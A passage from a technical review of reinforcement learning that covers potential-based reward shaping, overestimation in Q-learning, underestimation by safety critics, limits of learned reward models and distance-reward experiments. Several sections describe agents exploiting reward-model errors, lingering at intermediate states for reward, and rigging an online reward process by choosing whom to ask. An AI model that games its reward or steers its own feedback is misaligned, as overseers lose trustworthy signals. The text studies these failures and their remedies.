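The designer can also store both original potentials with the move. The potentials then still cancel along the path the agent took, but a random sample from the buffer can combine moves recorded under different potentials. Suppose it contains a recent fall, recorded when the pit's potential was 2, and an older step from the pit to the goal, recorded when it was 1. With the exact values elsewhere and c = 0.5, the reward is −0.5 + 1.8 − 0.729 = 0.571 for the fall and 0 for the exit. Q-learning joins the two moves and values the pit route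 at 0.571, against 0 for the safe one. The error fades once the potential settles and the old records leave the buffer.

Bahrpeyma suggests freezing the potential for a stretch of training and emptying the buffer before each revision, which discards usable experience. The review found no controlled study of which approach works best. An agent that trains only on fresh experience avoids the storage problem, but its rewards still shift.

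*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a method that periodically retrains its potential and recomputes the stored rewards, and it relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for its guarantee. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description whether the method updates both terms, but concludes that the theorem would not establish that guarantee in either case.

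When the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, the shaping terms still cancel along every path if they are paired correctly, but the reward for a move depends on the agent's internal parameters. The same move can therefore earn different rewards at different times. Bahrpeyma argues that the shaped problem is then a proper decision task only if its state includes those parameters. A proof about that enlarged task does not establish that the original task keeps its optimal policies. If the potential instead follows a schedule fixed in advance, only the time needs to be added to the state.

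The agent also learns its values from rewards that those same values have altered, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose the potential is the agent's current estimate of the best shaped Q-value in each state. If learning converges, then Φ(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s), so the potential converges to half the true value. On the grid with c = 0.5, the first shaped reward is then about −0.41 towards the pit and 0 towards safety, so the guidance still favours safety. Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, which uses the agent's state values as a potential, has convergence results for values stored in a table. Bahrpeyma notes that such results do not establish what happens when a neural network learns from replayed experience.

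A neural network will also generally give terminal states a nonzero potential unless the designer overrides it. Even a correctly built potential preserves only the intended optimum. Bahrpeyma treats two other properties as separate: whether learning stays stable, and whether the source of guidance stays accurate in the states the agent comes to visit.

### Advice turned into a potential

People often find it easier to reward particular moves than to score states. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a changing potential. A secondary learner estimates a potential Φ(s,a) for each state and action, using the advice with its sign reversed as its reward. Once the estimate settles, it satisfies on average

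Φ(s,a) = −advice + γΦ(s',a').

Rearranging gives γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = advice, so the shaping term gives the agent exactly the bonus the adviser intended. This should cause concern, because an unrestricted bonus for chosen moves made the bicycle agent ride in circles.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The shaping terms sum to −Φ(s,a), which differs between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add the current potential Φ(s,a) back at each step before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues had instead used the initial potential as the correction, and had set it to zero so that no correction would be needed. The initial potential is the right correction only for the agent's first move.

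Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. In the average of 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the shortest route, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. With the correct term added back, the agent did learn the shortest route, but it learned more slowly than an unshaped agent even when the advice was good. Good advice makes the potential increasingly negative, so the agent adds back a lower number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended moves.

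Their repair, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward, separately learns the long-term value of following the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q-value + ξ × value of the advice.

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice has no influence, so the agent can converge to the optimal policy no matter how bad the advice was. With good advice, the agent learned faster than an unshaped agent on the 20 by 20 grid and in the pole-balancing task.

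Behboudian and colleagues chose C according to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best setting was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who can't tell good advice from bad can't choose C this way, and the wrong choice can be harmful when mistakes do damage. Suppose an adviser on the six-cell grid gives a bonus of 1 for entering the pit, and C = 50. Even an agent with exact Q-values would prefer the pit while ξ exceeds 0.729 − 0.4 = 0.329, so it would enter the pit in each of the first 34 episodes.

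### A shorter horizon

A good potential makes short-sighted decisions safe, but an ordinary learning algorithm has no way of knowing this and continues to work out the distant consequences of each move. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the horizon as well. Given a guess h(s) at the optimal value of each state, they train the agent on an altered task:

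reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s'), discount factor λγ.

At λ = 1, this is the original task. At λ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward and the guessed value of the next state. Between these values, a higher λ means that more long-term information comes from experience and less from the guess. With γ = 0.99, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − λγ), from 100 steps to about 17. During training, λ rises towards 1, which gradually removes the guess.

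Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall from the optimum in the original task is the sum of regret and bias. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best policy for the altered task. Bias is the loss from solving the altered task instead of the original one. A smaller λ makes regret easier to reduce with limited experience, but it also increases the bias caused by a bad guess.

Unlike shaping, this guidance can change the best policy, as the overrated pit shows. With c = 0.5 and an error of e in the pit's value alone, the pit route scores higher than the safe route in the altered task once (1 − λ)e exceeds 0.366. This requires an error of 0.37 at λ = 0, 0.73 at λ = 0.5, and 3.7 at λ = 0.9. More training at the same λ won't help, because the pit route is then better than the safe route in the task being trained on.

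At λ = 0 and e = 0.5, the agent would stay in the pit, because standing still there scores 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and stepping to the goal scores 1. Its true return is −0.5, which is 1.229 below the optimum. Its policy is optimal for the altered task, so its regret is zero and the whole shortfall is bias.

If the guess is within ε of the true value in every state, after adding whatever constant fits best, the bias is at most

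ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the limit is 100ε at λ = 0 and about 30ε at λ = 0.5. In the pit example, ε is 0.25 because the constant can split the error of 0.5 evenly between the pit and the other cells. The limit at λ = 0 is then 25, about twenty times the actual loss, so the bound gives little practical reassurance.

According to a second result, the bias depends on how far the guess underrates states on the optimal route and how far it overrates states that the agent visits. Cheng and colleagues call a guess improvable if, in every state, the best move found by looking one step ahead is worth at least as much as the guess. They prove that overrating then adds no bias. The overrated pit fails this test because no move from it is worth 1 + e. The true value function of any policy passes the test, and pessimistic algorithms can learn suitable guesses from recorded data.

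A pessimistic value estimate can still lead the agent into danger. One example is the value function of a policy that always walks from the start into the pit and then to the goal, and that returns to the start from (0,1). This estimate is improvable, and its value at (0,1) is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. At λ = 0, stepping into the pit scores −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 and stepping up scores 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324, so the agent walks into the pit as the old policy did. The proof requires recorded data that cover the states on the optimal route, and data from an unsafe policy may not cover them.

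Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. In a reaching task with sparse reward, they built h mainly from the distance between the robot's hand and the target. Shortening the horizon led to fast learning, while a standard algorithm struggled both alone and with the same h as a potential. In four tasks with dense reward, they learned h from the returns of earlier policies. Learning sped up in all four, but the gain was minor in one, and in another the agent may have settled in a worse local optimum. They tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task, which may explain part of the advantage over shaping. The reaching result also shows that a distance rule can fail as a potential and still work well with a shortened horizon.

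### Corrections that depend on the action

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies by making the total shaping reward independent of the agent's actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this condition is stricter than necessary. For example, doubling the task reward changes no optimal policy, even though the added return depends on the agent's actions.

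Their method starts from any bonus and changes it only where it would reverse a preference. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy according to the task estimates, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action is at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that the action does not look worse overall.

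Suppose that a designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering the pit, with c = 0.5 and exact estimates. The pit route is worth 0.4 and the safe route 0.729, so the method cuts the bonus to just under 0.329 and the safe route still has the higher total. If the task estimate overrates the pit route by more than 0.329, the method treats the fall as a good action and gives the full bonus.

The proof assumes that the values are accurate and that the learning algorithm converges only to stable policies, roughly those for which changing one action in one state would never be clearly preferable. Forbes and colleagues extend it to estimated values by assuming that the estimates converge with bounded error. Like the other guarantees, this one does not limit violations during training.

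The method was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, using a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Such bonuses are known to draw agents in this game into risky behaviour around the skulls that can kill them. An earlier potential-based method adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts it all at the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, the amount subtracted can exceed the original bonus by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. The agent responded by never moving and scored nothing. A version that subtracted each bonus one step later did learn, but scored significantly below an agent with the uncorrected bonus.

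Forbes and colleagues also adapted Behboudian and colleagues' fading weight to this bonus and set it to reach zero halfway through training. Scores fell sharply as the weight approached zero and did not recover. All three versions of the new method beat the fading bonus over 20 runs each. The best version, which phased in its correction gradually, also beat the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game, and that version's correction reaches full strength only at the end of training.

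## Errors in learned rewards and Q-values

When a learned estimate serves only as a potential, its errors slow learning but don't change the optimal policy. Most learned estimates lack this protection. A Q-learner acts on its own estimates, a safety critic's estimates determine which actions count as safe, and a reward model often replaces the task reward. The agent then looks for actions that score well, which may be good actions or ones whose scores are too favourable.

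### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose a state offers two actions that are both truly worth 0, and the estimate for each is +1 or −1 with even odds. Each estimate is right on average. But Q-learning uses the larger of the two, which is −1 only if both are, and that happens a quarter of the time. The expected maximum is

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5.

With ten actions, all the estimates are −1 only once in 1,024 cases, and the expected maximum is 1 − 2/1,024 = 0.998.

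This maximisation bias can arise whatever the source of the errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) considered a state where all m actions have the same true value and the errors sum to zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). They also produced the bias without randomness, by fitting polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample but overestimated more in the states between them, which is a concern for neural networks because they are very flexible.

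In practice, the errors differ across states and actions, which does harm because it can change the ranking of actions. An equal error everywhere would leave the ranking the same. Each update also copies an inflated value to the state before it, just as the reward spread backwards through Murphy's corridor.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and updating one of them at random after each step. The update for Q₁ is

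Q₁(s,a) ← Q₁(s,a) + η [ r + γQ₂(s',a*) − Q₁(s,a) ],

where a* is the action with the highest entry in Q₁ for state s'. One table picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the example with two worthless actions, Q₁ tends to pick an action that it overrates, but the error in Q₂ for that action is still as likely to be −1 as +1. The expected value is therefore 0, which is correct.

When the true values differ, the double estimate is too low instead. At the start of the six-cell grid with c = 0.5, the pit route is worth 0.4 and the safe route 0.729. If each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, a table ranks the pit first a quarter of the time. The ordinary maximum averages 1.147, which is 0.418 too high. The double estimate averages ¾ × 0.729 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.647, which is 0.082 too low. This error is much smaller, but a single table still ranks the pit first a quarter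 of the time, because the method corrects the value passed back to earlier states but does not remove the noise from the ranking.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari games and compared its predicted returns with the returns its policies earned. The predictions were consistently too high, sometimes vastly. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. Their Double DQN, which uses a delayed copy of the network as the second estimator, predicted returns more accurately and scored much higher on several games.

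Double DQN still overestimates somewhat because the delayed copy of its Q-network shares many of the original's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trained two sets of Q-values on different samples of experience. This reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games, with five runs per game.

### Why danger estimates err low

A safety critic has the same problem with the sign reversed, because the agent chooses actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have an expected cost of 2, and the critic independently estimates each at 1 or 3 with even odds. The lower estimate averages 1.5. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages 1.002, about half the true expected cost.

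*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that underestimating cost can do more damage than overestimating reward. An action with high reward and an underestimated cost looks attractive and safe, so the agent takes it and violates the constraint.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined methods that penalise constraint costs with an adjustable weight. Whenever the weight is above zero, the policy shifts towards actions with low estimated costs, including those whose cost the critic understates. The critic then learns other estimates from these low ones, and the bias can accumulate. The study compared the cost estimates of one such method, SAC-Lag, with the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. SAC-Lag severely underestimated the cost and complied poorly with the cost limit.

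The usual remedy is to train several critics and combine their estimates cautiously. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses an upper confidence bound, and *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest estimate, which it describes as a heuristic. How well the highest estimate works depends on the number of actions. The following averages extend the example above, in which every action has a true cost of 2 and each critic's error is independently +1 or −1.

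| Critics | Lowest estimate, 2 actions | Lowest estimate, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.002 |
| 2 | 2.125 | 1.113 |
| 5 | 2.877 | 2.456 |

Two critics are enough for two actions, but with ten actions, both critics usually underrate at least one. Real critics also share some errors because they learn from much the same data, so a group of five is less cautious than the table suggests.

### What data can identify about a reward

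A reward model usually learns from demonstrations or from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two pieces of behaviour. Even unlimited data may fit many different rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which rewards remain possible given each type of data.

Suppose an expert always takes the safe route on the six-cell grid. A learner that knows the other rewards can infer that c is above 0.171, but can't tell whether it is 0.2 or 5. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the grid stays the same, because the safe route is optimal for every c above 0.171. But if a new wall lengthened the safe route to six moves, its return would fall to 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the pit route would be better for any c below 0.31. An agent that had settled on c = 0.2 would then walk into the pit,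 which would be a mistake if the true value were 0.5.

Comparisons can reveal how much better one piece of behaviour is than another, partly because people make mistakes. The standard model assumes that the chance of choosing one over the other is a logistic function of the difference in their returns. With the usual scaling, people choose the better one 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2. A judge who never erred would reveal only the order, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, someone may rank reaching the goal above waiting and waiting above a fall, but this doesn't settle whether waiting is better than an even chance of the goal or a fall.

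Under the standard model, Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward for every possible move. Comparisons between complete episodes determine less about the reward. For example, they can't be used to identify a shaping term whose potential is the same in every start state, but such a term doesn't change the optimal policies. For most types of data, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent acts in the environment where people collected the data.

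A change of environment can remove that assurance entirely. Suppose an action leads to state A or B with equal probability. Its Q-value depends only on the average reward, so a reward of 1 in both states fits the data as well as 11 in A and −9 in B. If the action always leads to A in the new environment, the first reward function predicts a reward of 1 and the second predicts 11. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a reward may depend on the resulting state, any data that could be calculated from Q-values, including demonstrations, does not constrain the expected reward at all wherever an action's effects have changed. A reward that a robot learns in a simulator could therefore be adequate there but not in a slightly different real building.

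### Low training error, high regret

Designers train reward models on finite data and usually judge them by their average error on similar data. This average can be tiny even when the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, is large.

In the six-cell grid with c = 0.5, suppose 1% of the recorded moves are steps into the pit. The reward model predicts 0 instead of −0.5 for these moves and is right about all the others, so its average error is 0.005. An agent trained on this model takes the direct route, which has a predicted return of 0.9 but a true return of 0.4. The safe route returns 0.729, so the agent's regret is 0.329. If only one recorded move in 10,000 were a step into the pit, the average error would fall to 0.00005, but the regret would still be 0.329.

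The two measures differ because the training error weights each move by how often it occurs in the data, whereas regret depends on the moves the agent makes. Optimisation left the reward model unchanged but led the agent to the pit, where the model was wrong. Half of the agent's moves are steps into the pit, and the model's average error on those steps and the exits that follow is 0.25, fifty times the training error.

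A low training error does limit regret if the data cover every move well enough. If the reward model is never wrong by more than δ, then no policy's return is wrong by more than δ/(1 − γ). The agent can overrate its own policy by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so its regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). If every possible move makes up at least a share p of the data, an average error of e means that the error on any one move is at most e/p. The limit on regret is then

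2e / [p(1 − γ)].

With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit on regret is 2,000e, so guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. In a large task, p is far smaller, and most possible moves never appear in the data, so the formula gives no limit.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) makes the same point about learning from recorded data, where estimates are accurate for all options only if the data include enough examples of each. For learning from human preferences, *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that a policy that simply maximises the learned reward may fail when the data cover good policies poorly.

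Designers can improve coverage by asking people to judge the agent's latest behaviour and retraining the reward model. On the grid, this would soon correct the error, because the agent keeps producing examples of the pit. But the agent has to fall in before anyone can label the fall, so the approach suits a simulator better than a real robot.

### Means mistaken for ends

Good coverage does not help if the reward model learns to reward the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a small reward for a step towards the goal ruins the outcome. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) use the same example.

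| State | Task reward per step | Available moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to reach the means, which succeeds with probability ε |
| Means | −1 | Stay, or go to the goal |
| Goal | M | Return to the common state |

The agent aims to maximize its long-run average reward per step. Let ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. This is the best policy, and the worst is to stay at the means forever, which earns −1 per step.

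Suppose that a learned reward is correct except that it gives M/20 = 5 at the means. Under this reward, the best policy for the task earns 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stops there and ends up with the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.99 at the means causes this, even though the goal's reward is 100. The agent can collect the goal's reward only once every 102 steps, but it can collect the reward at the means at every step.

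Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value:

learned reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × optimal value.

The means has a negative reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. With the numbers above, its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state, and the agent stops at the means if β exceeds about 0.02. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the same failure occurs if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar failures wherever high rewards are hard to collect often and the agent can stay in a state with high value and low reward.

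Human comparisons can easily produce this mixture. Someone who watches two short clips may prefer the one that ends closer to success, even if neither clip contains any reward. In the standard model, every preference is due to reward received during the clip, so fitting the model to these preferences assigns reward to being close to success. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the optimal value plus a constant if people judge clips by the reward received plus the value of the last state, and each comparison is between two single moves from the same state. The result also requires unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for comparisons holds only if people judge by reward alone.

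Marklund and colleagues point to earlier Atari experiments as evidence that this happens in practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and rarely jumped up to catch him. These cases fit the theory, though they do not measure how much of the learned reward was value.

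The same error can occur with a hand-written rule, because any reward for being in a promising state is a reward for progress. If −distance replaces the task reward in the three-state example, the agent receives −2 per step in the common state, −1 at the means and 0 at the goal. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, while repeatedly going to the goal earns −201 every 102 steps, or −1.97 per step, so the agent again stops at the means. Learning the distances from data would make no difference. The same scores would be harmless if used as potentials, because the agent would then receive reward only for changes in progress.

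Even if the episode ends at the goal, an agent may still stay at an intermediate state to collect rewards. Suppose it receives a reward of m per step at the intermediate state and a single reward of M at the goal. An agent with discount factor γ prefers to stay at the intermediate state when m exceeds (1 − γ)M. At γ = 0.99, m only needs to exceed 1% of M. Making all the intermediate rewards negative avoids this.

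People sometimes judge an action against the best one available, rather than by how promising the resulting state is. The learned reward then approximates the optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), which is the shaped reward under a perfect potential. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an exact advantage preserves the optimal policies when used as a reward, but that agents performed poorly with learned approximations of it in episodic tasks.

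### Rewards the agent can influence

If the reward model keeps learning while the agent acts, the agent's behaviour affects what it will later be rewarded for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The first answer determines whether the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker or 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother always recommends banking and the father medicine, a child who maximises expected reward asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so carries a penalty of 1 under either reward, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

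Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning the agent's choices change the reward it can expect to learn. In an uninfluenceable process, the learned reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either one reveals which reward is correct.

The test used a grid of four cells by three. The agent started with the money just north of it, a stethoscope just south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The money gave 10 under the banker reward, and the stethoscope gave 1 under the doctor reward. If the agent asked neither parent, its reward was the average of the banker and doctor rewards. The mother's answer counted as correct. The agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs per setting. The agent's state included its current belief about the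 reward, so it could learn how its actions changed that belief.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Return by its own reward | Return by the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

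In the first case, the agent avoided asking because either answer would have made the money worthless. In the second, it took four extra steps to get an answer that was already certain. In the third, both parents were equally likely to say banker, so the agent could not change the average reward it would learn, but it still learned from the wrong person because he was closer.

Their remedy is to define the correct reward as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, which here was to walk straight to the mother. An agent using this definition could not gain by avoiding her or asking someone else. Measured by the correct reward, it earned 0.9, 9.9 and 5.0 in the three cases. To apply the remedy elsewhere, a designer must choose a suitable default, and the agent must be able to work out what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues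 also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

Freezing a learned reward model before the agent starts training prevents the agent from influencing it, but the model then can't learn about the unfamiliar states that the agent reaches. Retraining the model on the agent's behaviour lets it learn about those states, but also lets the agent influence it again.

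### Discounting uncertain reward

The main reply to these problems is to give less credit to rewards that the learner is unsure about. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states a common form:

cautious reward = estimated reward − β × uncertainty.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty and should be large enough that the cautious reward does not exceed the true one. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rewards that are plausible given the data.

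Either method would help the agent whose reward model overlooked the pit. The model predicts 0 for a step into the pit, so a penalty above 0.171 for that step would make the safe route look better, provided the data cover the safe route well and its penalties are negligible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains more generally that a cautious learner can match any policy that the data cover well, without good data on all the others. But caution also keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. If the data came from someone who always walked through the pit, the safe route would be the uncertain one, and the penalty could steer the agent away from it.

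Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a method that divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent keeps five Q-value estimates for each action and also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It scores an action as

average Q-value / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)],

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the five estimates, σₕ is that of the three ratings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. If both standard deviations are 1, the score is a third of the average Q-value.

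The main tests used grids with a goal worth 10, a penalty of 0.1 per step, and traps that added 4 to the training reward but lowered the task reward. Each experiment had ten runs. On the six-by-six grid, an ordinary Q-learner finished with an average of 16.2 trap visits and the new method with about 0. Measuring the agent's own uncertainty and annotator disagreement without using either to discount the score left 13.5 visits. Discounting by the agent's uncertainty alone gave 4, and by annotator disagreement alone gave 9.

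In the last 100 episodes on the ten-by-ten grid, the new method made 274 trap visits, 93.6% fewer than DQN's roughly 4,290. Three methods that limit policy changes, constrain costs or penalise unfamiliar actions made between 4,301 and 4,367. A separate comparison over the same number of final episodes, on a grid of the same size, lists only 10 visits for the new method and 141 for the baseline. Singha does not explain why the two comparisons differ. When ratings were made increasingly noisy in another test, average safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for the baselines but only from 0.3 to 0.4 for the new method.

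It is less clear that the agent did its task, since an agent that never moved would also have avoided every trap. Its final task return on the six-by-six grid was −4.0, the total penalty for 40 steps, which is the maximum episode length. This suggests that it often ran out of time without reaching the goal. But its return under the training reward was 9.1, which would fit an agent that did reach the goal. The reported gap between the two returns is 3.2, but the listed figures differ by 13.1. On the ten-by-ten grid, the agent's mean reward was 1.23, whereas a direct route to the goal that avoided the traps would have earned about 8.

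The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to detect. One of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so high disagreement marked the traps. The experiment shows that discounting can work when annotators disagree most about the states where the reward is wrong. It does not test whether real people disagree in this way, and Singha lists the lack of human annotators as a limitation.

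Dividing Q-values by uncertainty can also make a bad action look better when the values are negative. An action with an average Q-value of −0.5 and a divisor of 3 scores −0.17, so the agent prefers it to a well-understood action worth −0.3. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty avoids this problem. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive Q-value. The convergence proof covers a different rule, in which a fixed weight multiplies each reward, while the tested agent divides whole Q-values by an uncertainty that changes during training.

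No form of discounting helps when the learner's estimate is wrong but its uncertainty is low. Singha assumes that an upper bound on the reward's error rises with the two uncertainties, so low uncertainty should mean a small error. But five networks that learn from the same data can agree on the same mistake, and people who share a misconception will give similar ratings. More data can make this worse. In the three-state example, if people judge each move by the value of the state it leads to, additional comparisons bring every reward model closer to the same wrong reward. With a reward of 5 at the means and no disagreement, the discount is zero and the agent stops there. Even a two-thirds discount would leave a reward of 1.67, well above the 0.99 needed to keep the agent from going on to the goal.

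## Experiments on learning speed and success

A shaping term can leave the best policy unchanged without helping an agent find it, so only experiments can show whether distance rewards and learned estimates speed up learning. For distance rewards, results range from complete failure to clear success, depending mostly on the task.

### Three robot-arm tasks

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table to a target, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and moving it to a target in the air. The task reward was −1 at every step when the object was further from the target than a set tolerance, and 0 otherwise.

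The experiments used DDPG, an algorithm related to Q-learning that handles continuous movements. One neural network estimates Q-values, and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. DDPG solved none of the tasks with the sparse reward alone.

Hindsight Experience Replay lets the agent learn from its failures. After each episode, the algorithm stores every move with the original target and again with a substitute target, such as the place where the object ended up. A shot that missed its target then becomes an example of how to hit a different one. The policy takes the target as an input, so what it learns about one target can carry over to others. With this addition, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly on average across five runs. The lifting task needed extra help, so half of its training episodes started with the box already in the gripper.

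Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with one based on distance:

λ|g − x|ᵖ − |g − x'|ᵖ

Here g is the target, x and x' are the object's positions before and after the move, p is an exponent, and λ is 0 or 1. The reward is minus the distance after the move when λ = 0, and the reduction in distance when λ = 1. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version of this reward, including the best one (λ = 0 and p = 2), with or without hindsight replay. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object didn't help either.

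The version with λ = 1 resembles a potential-based term, but it lacks the factor γ and is not added to a task reward. Because these episodes were treated as endless, its discounted total is a constant plus (1 − γ) times the total for λ = 0. The two versions therefore favour the same policies, but at γ = 0.98 the differences in return between policies are 50 times smaller with λ = 1.

Andrychowicz and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the reward did not match the test of success, which was whether the object was close enough to the target at the end of the episode. The other is that a distance reward discourages exploration by punishing clumsy moves. In some experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

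A small calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose the box is 10 cm from the target, and an unskilled push is equally likely to move it 2 cm closer or 2 cm further away. The squared distance becomes 64 or 144, an average of 104, compared with 100 if the arm leaves the box alone. An agent that can't yet aim therefore does better by doing nothing. Under the sparse reward, both choices earn −1, so pushing is no worse than doing nothing.

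The test used distance as a replacement reward, which limits what it shows about shaping. On the NIPS review page for *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), one reviewer objected that the shaping was not potential-based and asked which technique would do better if both had the same subgoals. Another reviewer asked for a test on a task where shaping was already known to work. Andrychowicz and colleagues noted that a distance reward solves a simpler task in the paper, in which the agent flips bits to match a target string.

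### Paired episodes in a maze

Distance rewards have a more obvious weakness when the route to the goal first leads away from it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied this problem in two mazes. Their plain distance reward, given once at the end of the episode, was 1 if the agent ended close enough to the goal and minus the remaining distance otherwise. The agent still had to reach the goal to get the highest reward, but a dead end near the goal could be a local optimum, where every small change in behaviour lowers the reward.

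Their method, Sibling Rivalry, uses pairs of episodes to detect such traps:

1. The agent runs two episodes with the same policy, starting state and goal.
2. The algorithm checks which episode ended closer to the goal.
3. It recalculates both rewards, treating the end of the other episode as a place to avoid. An episode that reached the goal gets 1. Any other gets minus its distance to the goal plus its distance to the other episode's end, capped at 0.
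4. It always trains on the episode that ended further from the goal. It trains on the closer one only if that episode reached the goal or if the two ended within a distance ε of each other.
5. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy, and the process repeats.

Suppose one episode ends at a wall, 3 units from the goal. The other ends 5 units from the goal and 4 from the wall, so its new reward is −5 + 4 = −1. If it had ended 3.5 units from the goal and 0.5 from the wall, its reward would have been −3. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for ending somewhere new, even though that place is further from the goal. With ε = 2, the algorithm ignores the episode that ended at the wall when the other ends 4 units away from it, so the agent doesn't learn to repeat that episode.

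The bonus for avoiding the other episode disappears as the agent masters the task. If that episode ended at the goal, the two distances cancel, and the reward becomes 1 for success and 0 for failure.

In the first maze, the agent moved a point around a 10 by 10 area and could see its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. Trott and colleagues trained both agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy using fresh episodes. With the plain distance reward, neither agent reached the goal in any run, and the point agent kept ending up in a corridor at the top of its maze. With Sibling Rivalry, both agents found the goal in all five runs. Five runs per method is a small sample, but if the methods were equally good, such a complete split would occur less than 1% of the time.

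Methods that relied on sparse reward did worse. Hindsight replay found the goal in one of five runs in the point maze and in three of five in the robot maze, where its success rate stayed low. A method with a bonus for surprising observations succeeded in two of five runs in the robot maze.

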